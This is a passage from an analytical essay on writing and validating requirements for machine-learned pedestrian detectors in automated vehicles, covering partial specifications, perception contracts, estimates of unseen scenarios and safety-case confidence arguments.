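Suppose that two reviewers find 10 and 8 problems, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. They have found 14 different problems, so about six remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Shared blind spots make a review look more complete than it is. If both reviewers find the same eight obvious problems and cannot see the other twelve, the estimate is 8 × 8 ÷ 8 = 8, which suggests that none remain.

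Reviews usually rely on independence and diverse expertise to keep reviewers from missing the same gaps. SMIRK's reviewers read alone before they met, which kept the first person to speak from directing everyone else's attention, and their assigned perspectives made them less likely to all look for the same things. But they all worked in the same industry and belonged to organisations that took part in the project. Someone from outside the industry, such as a person who repairs rural roads, might have asked about work clothes.

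The separate test team was independent of the model's developers, but it took the requirements as given. To find omissions in the requirements, a project needs independent people when it writes and validates them, not only when it tests the model.

Because the safety case is public, people outside the project can look for what its reviewers missed. The figures for the road worker are available only because Borg and colleagues released such detailed results. But their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project removed most of the records of who had contributed what. As a result, outsiders can read the requirements the reviewers added, but they cannot easily judge how independent each reviewer was of the people who wrote the other requirements.

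## Requirements for perception that do not define a pedestrian

Engineers can write testable requirements for a detector like SMIRK's without fully defining a pedestrian. They can state rules that every correct answer satisfies, use human eyesight as the reference, or limit the detector's errors to a level that keeps the vehicle safe.

### Rules that every correct answer satisfies

Salay and Czarnecki call such a set of rules a partial specification and want engineers to write the strongest one they can, so that the training examples only have to supply the rest. Take a detector that answers "yes" or "no" to whether an object i is a pedestrian. With F(i) for its answer, the basic rules have the form

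C_suf(i) ⇒ F(i) = yes

F(i) = yes ⇒ C_nec(i)

C_suf is a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing. C_nec is a necessary condition, such as being less than 8 feet tall. Salay and Czarnecki qualify both examples with "with high likelihood", so both allow exceptions.

An invariance is a change to the input that must not change the answer, such as moving the person across the image or adding snow. Engineers can also use context (a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin) or statistics, such as the usual distribution of people's heights. These rules are useful at several points in development:

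| Rule | Data and training | Testing | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 feet tall | Create examples of non-pedestrians | Look for taller objects that get a "yes" | Question a "pedestrian" above the limit |
| Standing, with all limbs visible | Create examples of pedestrians | Check that all such figures get a "yes" | Answer "yes" without consulting the network |
| Snow does not matter | Add artificial snow to pictures; penalise changed answers | Compare answers with and without snow | Compare answers for altered copies of an image |
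| Usual distribution of heights | Find groups with too few examples | Check the test set in the same way | Notice when the people the car meets differ from the data |

Borg and colleagues built a small rule engine into SMIRK, which uses heuristics such as "pedestrians do not fly". A limit on pedestrian speed would work similarly. In SMIRK's operational design domain, no pedestrian moves faster than 15 km/h, or about 42 centimetres between images at ten images per second. If a pedestrian's reported position jumps three metres from one image to the next, at least one of the positions must be wrong.

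A detector can satisfy all of these rules and still miss someone. Suppose it outputs "no" for a wheelchair user in the car's lane. The height limit applies only to "yes" outputs, and the sufficient condition applies only to people who are standing. If the detector also outputs "no" when engineers shift the image or add snow, it satisfies the invariances too. The speed limit does not apply because the detector reported no position. False alarms can also pass. A detector that mistakes a post box for a pedestrian still meets the height limit, because the post box is less than 8 feet tall.

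Engineers could add a sufficient condition for wheelchair users, but then they would need others for crawling children and people who have fallen. They would also face what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", so checking the condition requires another detector. Engineers could use a model of how body parts fit together, but they would have to train part of that from examples too.

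A rule can also be wrong in practice. Software that estimates height from a camera image multiplies the object's apparent size by its estimated distance. If the estimated distance is a third too long, the software measures a six-foot adult as eight feet tall, and a filter based on the height limit would discard a real person. SMIRK's safety cage made a similar mistake with road workers. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the same limit more cautiously. When the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the software treats the object as a pedestrian if it is less than eight feet tall. This helps only if the detector has reported a possible pedestrian.

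They also suggest avoiding the concept of a pedestrian altogether. A car may be able to avoid collisions just by distinguishing objects from empty space, a task that engineers might be able to specify completely and program without machine learning. But Uber's software in Tempe registered an object 5.6 seconds before the impact and still failed to predict where the woman was going. Knowing what an object is helps in predicting its path.

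### Human eyesight as the reference

An invariance needs a limit, because enough snow hides a person completely. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit at the point where people begin to make more mistakes. Hu, Salay and colleagues had already tried the idea on an object detector in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020).

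The researchers first needed a way to measure how much an image has changed. The settings of an image filter are a poor measure, because the same increase in brightness can improve a dark picture and ruin a bright one. They instead defined a quantity called visual change, Δv, using existing measures of image quality:

Δv = 0 if people cannot see the change, or if it improves the picture

Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

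VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, and it equals 1 for a perfect copy. A Δv near 1 therefore means that little of that information remains.

They chose realistic changes by going through a checklist of hazards for computer vision, keeping 954 of its 1,470 entries. They tested eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, blur, noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour shift.

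About 2,000 people took part online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and the participant said whether it had contained a car. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The researchers sorted the altered pictures by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. For frost, accuracy dropped at a Δv of 0.84, and people's answers became significantly less consistent at 0.91. This gave two requirements on a model:

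- For frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84, its accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals.
- For frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.91, it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered images.

The second requirement needs no correct labels, so engineers can test it on any collection of pictures.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls varied greatly. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, went only from 99.5% to 99.1% when noise was present. To pass, a model had to satisfy

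measured drop + 1.645 × standard deviation of the drop ≤ 0

For ResNet50 with noise, the left side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061, or about 0.015, so the model fails. But a model with a measured drop of zero would also fail, because the standard deviation is positive. To pass, a model has to do measurably better on damaged pictures than on clean ones, so the failure of every model is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test would be more reasonable if it allowed a small drop, fixed in advance.

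One model came first of seven on a standard benchmark for JPEG compression, but fifth for preserving accuracy when the researchers tested it over the whole range of compression that people tolerate. They attribute such differences to the benchmark's emphasis on mild changes.

Even a model that met both requirements might not be safe, because they only compare its results on altered images with its own results on the originals. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, ResNet50 recognises one of three original pictures and two of six altered ones, and it meets the accuracy requirement with a score of 33%. A model that always answered "no car" would also meet both requirements as they define them. Engineers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on original images.

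The human limit is also specific to the experiment. The researchers kept the viewing time short to compare people and machines fairly, but a driver can look for longer and see how things move. An attentive driver might therefore recognise a car through heavier frost than the participants could. The limit also depends on the images used, and for frost the accuracy limit was 0.84 on one image collection and 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. Hu and colleagues accept that each task and type of image needs its own experiment, so developers cannot simply reuse the limits for cars in a pedestrian detector.

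A car can also match human eyesight without matching human driving. People miss pedestrians in thick fog too, but a careful driver slows down. The requirement stops applying once Δv exceeds the limit, so a car whose detector meets it can drive into fog at full speed and hit somebody without violating it, which is a specification insufficiency. Engineers could not fix this by making the car slow down whenever Δv is too high, because calculating Δv requires a clean version of the same image, which a car on the road does not have. They would need some other measure of visibility.

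### A benchmark for the word "pedestrian"

Testing a detector on frosted and blurred images does not reveal whether it can recognize wheelchair users, because a detector that misses a wheelchair user in a clear image may also miss her in a frosted one. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019), Czarnecki and Salay ask for a concept specification that lists what can vary, including pose, activity, clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (2019), Rahimi, Guo and colleagues proposed extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for such concepts and using it to find gaps in both the data and the model.

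In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) tried to build a specification for "pedestrian". WordNet, a large database of English words, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot", which excludes wheelchair users and does not describe clothing or posture. The researchers therefore searched millions of books for terms that often appear within four words of "pedestrian". They found 265 and kept the 135 closest in meaning, including "wheelchair", "blind" and "jaywalking". They also ran an object detector on five image collections to find objects that usually appear with people, such as bags and jackets.

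Barzamini and colleagues turned these terms into simple statements, such as "a pedestrian may have a wheelchair", and looked for statements that no picture in a data set illustrated. They added pictures to fill the gaps and reported that this improved pedestrian detectors more than adding pictures at random.

Combining books and pictures is sensible, because image collections with no wheelchair users cannot supply the missing term. The word "jaywalking" is also encouraging, since Uber's design had left out jaywalking. But books contain what people choose to write about pedestrians, and a writer is more likely to call someone repairing a road a "worker" and someone lying in it a "victim". A search around the word "pedestrian" could easily miss both.

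Barzamini and Rahimi (2022), in *CADE*, generalised the method. Their program lists the features of a concept and removes those present in a data set, leaving the features the data set lacks. It found common weaknesses in three driving data sets. In a qualitative evaluation, about 75% of the topics it generated were relevant, but that figure does not measure how many relevant topics it missed. A data set that passes is complete only relative to the benchmark, even if everyone accepts the benchmark.

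### Perception contracts

Engineers can also work backwards from what the vehicle can tolerate. A perception contract specifies, for each true situation, which outputs the perception module may give. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the conditions it must meet. In slightly expanded notation, they are

Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every e in E′

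Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x)

Here x is the true state, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and e is the environment, such as the weather. The perception module h produces an output, the controller g turns it into steering and braking, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain, given the right control inputs. M(x) is the set of outputs the contract allows in state x, and E′ is the range of environments the contract covers.

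Conformance means that every output the module produces in those environments is on the permitted list, so the contract over-approximates the module. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe even if it gets the worst output on the list. Correctness concerns the closed loop of perception, control and motion, as does the analysis of whole encounters between aircraft.

The delivery van from the first section, an invented example, needs 13.3 metres to stop, including a half-second delay. Suppose it brakes when the reported distance to a person falls to 16 metres, and the contract allows an error of up to 2 metres. In the worst case, the van reacts when the person is 14 metres away, which is enough. With an allowed error of 3 metres, it might react at 13 metres and hit them. The calculation limits the detector's error without describing a pedestrian. It also rules out the answer "nobody there"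 for a person at 14 metres, because the van would then keep driving. Missing a wheelchair user would violate this contract, although it broke none of the rules in the partial specification.

Engineers still need a definition of a pedestrian when they check conformance. They have to compare the detector's output with the truth, so somebody must decide which objects in the test recordings are people. If the labellers overlook a person lying in the road, the test will not count the detector's failure to detect that person.

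The two conditions also need different evidence. Engineers can try to prove correctness if they have models of the controller and the vehicle. They generally depend on samples to check conformance, because nobody has a formula for how a neural network responds to every kind of fog. Miao and colleagues describe an earlier lane-keeping contract for which researchers verified correctness by analysing the program but checked conformance only against data.

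Their own experiments use contracts while the car is driving. The car does not know its true state, so the researchers reverse the contract to find which true states could have produced the current output. They trained a neural network to estimate this set from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, collected in three hours of simulated driving. The car then acts on the most dangerous state in the estimated set. For example, if the detector reported a distance of 20 metres but the true distance could be anywhere between 12 and 24, the car would act as if it were 12.

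Miao and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned detectors for vehicles and lanes, it was safe in only nine, all under clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, or 73%. Those runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not stay safe just by stopping or driving very slowly.

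The 73% figure does not apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers chose five extreme kinds of weather. Miao and colleagues report that in all 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the estimated set, so conformance failed. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their safety theorem requires the set to contain the true state every time, so the theorem is valid but does not apply to the system they built.

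The outcome also depended on the controller. Without the correction, each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios, in the same weather and on the same tracks. The correction made all 15 safe for one controller, 12 for another and only 6 for the third. A conformance percentage therefore does not determine how safe the car is, since some controllers seem to tolerate violations better than others.

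Every contract is also limited to its stated environment. Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to name the factors that matter most, so E′ omits any factor the experts forget.

### Requirements drafted by foundation models

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using foundation models, such as large language models, to help with what experts forget. The models would extract requirements from documents, translate domain knowledge into formal terms, and point out missing assumptions. A model might help draft the contract for a pedestrian detector. Zheng and colleagues want such a detector to report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable, and to answer "unknown" when those conditions do not hold.

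They do not want engineers to trust the drafts. People and formal tools would check whether a draft is well formed and consistent, whether any system could satisfy it, whether each part traces back to a system requirement, and whether it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. These checks can catch an invented or contradictory requirement, but most examine only what the model has written. A draft that omits wheelchair users can be consistent, satisfiable and fully traceable. Comparing it with observed behaviour would reveal the omission only if the observations included a wheelchair user.

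Zheng and colleagues' paper is a research agenda, so it proposes that a model can identify missing assumptions but does not test this. The nearest evidence in this line of work is that Barzamini and Rahimi's older text-mining methods found gaps in data sets. That result does not show how many omissions in a set of requirements a foundation model would find or miss.

Researchers could measure how well a language model finds missing requirements by deleting some from a finished set and counting how many the model restores. The model has probably read about the Tempe crash, so suggesting a requirement for jaywalkers would show little about its ability to anticipate a new hazard. Gaps discovered only after the model's training would be a better test. The researchers should also count useless suggestions, because an engineer who has to read 500 candidate requirements may reject the one that matters.

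## Estimating how many dangerous situations have not been seen

Perception contracts cover only the conditions that somebody thought to name. Nobody can list the others, but engineers can try to estimate how often a vehicle will meet them. ISO 21448 provides the usual framework. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the invented delivery van, the areas might contain:

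| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun, in which the detector misses adults | A standing adult in ordinary daylight |
| Unknown | A crouching child, before anyone has thought of one | A mannequin in a shop window that nobody has considered |

Once developers know about a hazardous scenario, they can change the system or restrict where it drives. They cannot do this for unknown scenarios, so they try to discover as many hazardous ones as they can. They will never find them all on an open road, so ISO devotes a separate clause to the remaining risk. One validation target it gives as an example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

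### Three calculations

A run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. In an invented example, the van completes 6,000 trips without hazardous behaviour. If its true rate were above 3/6,000, or one in 2,000 trips, a run this clean would have had less than a 5% chance, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The same formula gives the length of ISO's endurance run. To support a rate of one hazardous event in X hours, the vehicle has to drive about 3X hours without one. The bound includes unknown scenarios, because any hazardous behaviour would have counted, but it doesn't identify them.

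The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the surprises themselves. Engineers sort their observations into types, count the types that have appeared exactly once (N₁), and divide by the number of observations (n):

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ ÷ n

Suppose the van's engineers have logged 2,000 encounters with people in the road, and 14 types appear only once, such as a man carrying a ladder. The estimated share of future encounters that will be of a new type is 14 ÷ 2,000, or 0.7%. At 100 encounters a day, the van would meet something new about five times a week. The method works because if one encounter is removed from the log, its type will be missing from the rest only if it had appeared once, which is true of 14 of the 2,000 encounters. The estimate does not show how many types remain unseen or how dangerous they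 are.

Engineers also want to know when they can stop collecting data. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as the coupon collector's problem of how many stickers someone must buy to complete an album when some are rarer than others. The stickers are scenario types, such as a lane change or a car cutting in. Because the engineers have already seen every type on their list, the researchers add a hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed probability p_new and scale down the other probabilities so that the total remains 1. They then simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times. S is the number of draws by which 95% of the simulated collections are complete. If engineers have gathered more than S real scenarios and found no new type, they can stop.

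| Data set | Known types | Probability of the rarest | S for p_new = 0.001 | S for p_new = 0.0001 | S for p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, small | 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, large | 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, small | 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, large | 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Only the small city set is based on real driving data; the researchers made up the others. Most of the results are close to 3 ÷ p_new, which is the zero-failure formula rearranged. If the hypothetical type is much rarer than the rest, the collector has nearly always found all the others by the time it appears. The large city set differs because half of its known types are so rare that the collector has to wait for them as well. The highway figures in the last column are about 11% higher than the formula predicts,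 and the paper does not explain why.

For the large highway set, Hauer and colleagues assume 50,000 collected scenarios. Detecting a scenario type with a probability of 0.0001 at 99% confidence takes 46,561 scenarios, so they conclude that there is a 99% probability that no undiscovered type is that common. But the calculation shows only that if such a type existed, it would have had a 99% chance of appearing in the data. The probability that it exists also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Detecting a type ten times rarer would take 512,982 scenarios.

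Someone still has to choose p_new, which the researchers admit is difficult. A fleet that meets a million scenarios a day could encounter a type just below the 0.0001 limit almost 100 times a day. The calculation does not account for whether that type is harmless or deadly.

### What the calculations take for granted

All three calculations assume that conditions stay the same. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in mountains. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, make this dependence explicit by basing their failure estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. They propose re-estimating the key quantities throughout operation. The zero-failure bound may also no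 longer hold after a software update, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The observations must also be independent. If the van makes all 6,000 trips along one street at the same hour, it keeps meeting the same shopkeepers and schoolchildren. Those trips contain much less information than 6,000 trips on randomly chosen routes, but the formula gives the same bound for both.

The Good-Turing and coupon-collector calculations also need an agreed way to sort events into types. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tested how much the sorting matters. They trained a neural network to group three-second drone clips of German highway traffic into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For a p_new of 0.001, the number of scenarios needed was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and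 35,773 with 253.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that the number of types has no influence, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two contradict each other. Finer sorting creates rarer categories, and the large city set had already shown that rare known types raise the total. The network learned from 9,841 clips, so a category containing a single clip would need about 29,500 draws on its own, close to the figure for 128 categories. When p_new was 0.00001, lower than any category's probability could be, the number of categories made almost no difference.

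The researchers call their figures approximate because a formula required trillions of simulation runs and they stopped at 100,000. They appear to have set the permitted error to 0.01 scenarios, whereas Hauer and colleagues allow 1% of the average, so stopping early probably did little harm. Their choices about the data matter more. They balanced it so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of a real highway. Each clip also contains only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so ice or a mattress on the road cannot appear as a scenario type.

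The network also assigns every clip to the nearest existing category, so a new kind of traffic would be put in an old category and "no new type has appeared" would always be true. Hauer and colleagues noticed the same problem in the real city data, where people had defined six types in advance and fitted every recording into one of them. A stopping rule of this kind needs a category for recordings that fit no other, and someone to review them.

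### Many rare surprises

Even if every assumption held, testing might not reduce the risk much. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and engineers test it for a billion miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The engineers see only 1% of them, and after fixing those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

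Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail. Each rare type contributes almost nothing to the risk, but together the rare types make up most of it. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, with such a tail, developing a vehicle by driving it and fixing each failure might not work. The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish Koopman's two worlds, which both produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the first world, almost no surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimated probability that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99%.

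Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides. Companies could provide real evidence by publishing how many of their surprises were the first of their kind. There is still reason to expect a long list of dangerous situations, because familiar things can combine in unfamiliar ways. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A list containing "person", "pole" and "stop sign" would include neither rule.

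Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that industry standards concentrate on identified hazards, although a driverless car operates in an open world. One response is to limit the conditions in which the car may operate. Excluding snow, for example, removes every hazard involving snow, including those nobody has imagined, provided the car actually stays out of snow.

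### Counting use outside the domain

That condition can fail, so *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes it in the calculation. The paper's example is a hypothetical component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the vehicle must stay below 0.2%. If the car never left the domain, a test on 100,000 German images with stop signs would be enough, and the component would pass at 99.99% confidence with fewer than 149 misses.

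But the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Since nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

P(unsafe) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p_test is the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests support, and p_out is the probability of use outside the domain. The researchers then add further terms, and the failure rate that the tests may show changes with each one:

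| What the calculation includes | Highest permitted p_test |
|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| Use outside the domain, with p_out = 0.05% | 0.15% |
| A monitor that detects at least 30% of failures inside the domain | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects 49.5% of use outside the domain | 0.25% |

p_out is the weak point because it usually depends partly on expert judgement and grows as roads and signs change. Without any detection, a p_out of 0.2% would use up the entire target, whatever the test results. The calculation at least turns a vague worry about misuse into a number that a reviewer can challenge. Kläs and colleagues accept a number for the GPS check because fleet data record how often cars leave Germany. They recommend software that detects unfamiliar images as a final safeguard, but doubt that engineers can justify a detection rate for it.

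The formula does not cover new situations inside the domain, such as the crouching child in daylight. Engineers could also assume that the detector fails in all of these, by adding the Good-Turing estimate to p_out. With the van's estimate of 0.7%, however, the total would be more than three times the 0.2% target even if the detector had made no known mistakes. The assumption is too pessimistic, since a detector may well recognise a man with a ladder the first time one appears, but any lower failure rate for situations that nobody has seen would be a guess.

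### Searching instead of waiting

Engineers can also look for rare situations deliberately. Situation coverage measures how many of a list of external circumstances they have dealt with, unlike code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Shahbeigi and colleagues use situation coverage to write robustness requirements rather than tests in their work on degraded cameras. Each row of the grids stands for one combination of conditions, and the engineers attach a performance requirement to it. The rows together should cover the whole intended context, as should the partial operational domains used for lane centring.

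A row without a requirement reveals a gap before anyone gets hurt, but only if the row exists. The six factors for how people use the vehicle have 144 possible combinations, and the researchers keep 108 of them. If they wrongly removed any of the other 36 as contradictory, nobody will write a requirement for it. Coverage also ignores how often each situation occurs, so a coverage figure is not a probability. An engineer who has dealt with 251 of the 252 situations in the grids has covered 99.6% of them, but the missing one might be low light, which a car encounters every night. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, similarly ask whether recorded driving scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Roßberg and colleagues object that this approach describes scenarios with predefined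 tags, which cannot reveal a scenario that has no tag.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) look for test data that make a component fail. For instance, engineers check which combinations of listed conditions are missing from the test set, add images of them, and keep those that lower the component's score. A program can suggest combinations, but someone has to filter out improbable ones, such as sun, snow and a rainbow together. In case studies on stop signs and railway tracks, the components scored lower on the enlarged test sets. Sahu and Carlan regard this as a success because the new images had exposed weaknesses.

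The engineers chose the images for their difficulty, so those lower scores don't estimate how often the system would fail on the road. But a random sample large enough for the 3/n bound may contain hardly any of the difficult cases. Engineers need both kinds of sample and have to keep them separate.

### Learning after release

A fleet may eventually meet situations that testing missed, as Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show. The public bears the risk of these discoveries, and a larger fleet meets more surprises. At Koopman's rate of one per million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet two a week, and one ten times larger would meet twenty. Koopman argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for crashes before fixing problems. He also doubts that retraining always fixes a problem, especially when a single network handles everything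 from camera images to steering.

*CUBICS* describes how engineers could use the data from such a fleet to update the estimated failure probability for each situation, giving an observation only partial weight when they are unsure which situation the vehicle was in. In a synthetic case study, the method recovered the failure patterns the researchers built into the data. This shows that the calculation works when its assumptions are true, but real failures may not fit those assumptions.

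Remote staff can help with a surprise while it is happening, and Koopman considers them essential for driverless taxis outside very restricted conditions. The car must detect that it needs help, and the person must understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and rarely make mistakes. Detecting the need for help is especially difficult because ML components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Requests for help are also an incomplete record of surprises, because they omit every situation the car confidently misjudged.

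### Tests that inherit the gap

A statistical test has a more basic problem when the requirement is wrong. Suppose the van's engineers take 10,000 random images of people in the lane and, following the requirement, label only the standing adults. Fifty images show a crouching child and nobody else. The detector finds every adult and none of the children. The test records no failures, so the engineers claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. The claim is correct under the requirement, but the detector misses the person in 0.5% of the images. With a million images, the engineers could claim a rate below 0.0003%, even though the detector would miss about 5,000 children.

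Kläs and colleagues address the related problem of wrong labels that hide failures. They assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a dangerous miss, and add the share of wrong labels to the measured failure rate. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the component has to stay below 64 misses in 100,000 images instead of 149. Engineers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images and comparing the results. The comparison would not reveal the crouching children, because people following the same instructions would all leave them out.

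The Good-Turing estimate can fail in the same way. If the engineers' log has entries only for standing adults, a crouching child is never counted as a type seen once. To count such cases, the engineers need a signal that does not depend on the specification, such as a collision, a safety driver taking control, a complaint, or a lidar detecting something solid where the detector reports nobody. The cameras on Austin's school buses provided such a signal about Waymo's taxis.

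Every signal misses some dangerous situations. A near miss may leave no trace, and a second detector trained on the same labels may overlook the same children as the first. Engineers can reduce the problem by deciding before the test which events count as harm or surprise, whether or not they violate a requirement. The 3/n bound then applies to those events, including ones caused by a missing requirement. But the test must usually be much longer, because a detector can violate its requirements many times before it endangers anyone.

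## Arguing that the requirements are adequate, and how much confidence the argument earns

A detector can pass a statistical test against a requirement that leaves out crouching children, so engineers need a separate argument that the requirements are adequate. Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* presents such an argument and applies it to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The top claim is that the ML system fulfils its safety contract. This claim rests on others about the specification, the data, the design, the test results and operation after release. The specification claim is that the requirements on the network are complete, consistent and sufficient to keep the remaining risk acceptably low.

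### What the argument has to establish

Three narrower claims support the specification claim. The last column of the table applies them to the invented delivery van:

| Claim | Proposed evidence | What the van's engineers might present |
|---|---|---|
| The input domain is defined well enough for the requirements and the data to be complete | Standard vocabularies for describing scenes, known triggering conditions, observations | A list of the kinds of people on the route, past near misses, a week of video |
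| The requirements derived for the network cover everything that the AI system's own safety requirements demand, without contradictions | Safety analyses, systematic review (for example with a checklist) | An analysis of how many missed images in a row the van can tolerate |
| The system's performance limitations are defined well enough for the vehicle to behave safely despite them | Tests, formal verification, safety analyses | Tests showing that low sun hides adults, so that the van slows down when the sun is low |

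The claim about derived requirements is one of relative completeness, and like the AMLAS pattern it takes the allocated requirements as given. Burton and Herd acknowledge that a flaw in those requirements would undermine all three claims. They also expect engineers to discover some important properties only during testing or operation, so the derived requirements are unlikely to be complete at the first attempt.

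The claim about limitations requires only that engineers know where the network performs badly. The van can compensate for a weakness only if tests have revealed it. It can slow down in low sun, for example, because somebody has measured that problem.

### Grading the uncertainty

Even a claim with evidence beneath it may deserve little confidence. Burton and Herd therefore use a method that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon published in 2011, which separates the safety argument from a confidence argument about it. Engineers go through the safety argument and examine three kinds of assertion:

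- **Context:** the background information and assumptions are valid. For the van, one assumption is that it never leaves its route.
- **Evidence:** the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate. The week of video must be typical of the route.
- **Inference:** the claim follows from what supports it. Requirements that cover everyone in the video must also cover everyone the van will meet.

For each assertion, the engineers give grounds for believing it, identify the remaining uncertainties and explain why these are too small to cause concern. To grade the uncertainties, Burton and Herd use four levels from the economist Sheila Dow:

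| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random variation in the world | The number of people who step into the lane changes from day to day |
| 2 | Limited belief in a claim, given the evidence | After 1,000 test images, the true miss rate may differ from the measured one |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence behind the probability | All the test images come from one summer |
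| 4 | Ignorance of the structure itself | Nobody knows which characteristics of people affect the detector |

Uncertainty at any level can be mild, meaning that engineers know enough to make a precise judgement, or severe, meaning that they can make only a partial or imprecise one. At worst, they know too little to make any judgement. An argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is no worse than mild at each of the four levels.

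The definition of "pedestrian" falls on level 4. Burton and Herd write that engineers can describe the input domain only qualitatively at this level, so they may be severely uncertain about, or even ignorant of, relevant characteristics of pedestrians or their surroundings. A standard vocabulary may contain "adult", "child" and "cyclist", but it does not show whether posture or work clothes will cause errors in a particular network.

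More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. A million extra test images would narrow the range of plausible miss rates on level 2, and images taken in winter would help on level 3, but neither would reveal a problem with people the labellers' definition omits. Burton and Herd conclude that ignorance on level 4 can be resolved only from an external perspective with access to other knowledge. For SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, a road worker might have provided that perspective by asking about work clothes.

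The missing definition also weakens other parts of the argument. Many designs include software that detects inputs unlike the training data, as SMIRK's safety cage does. To measure how well this software works, engineers have to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar, so they need a definition of the familiar ones. The software is meant to catch pedestrians that the definition leaves out, but engineers need that same definition to test it.

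### Three remedies for a missing definition

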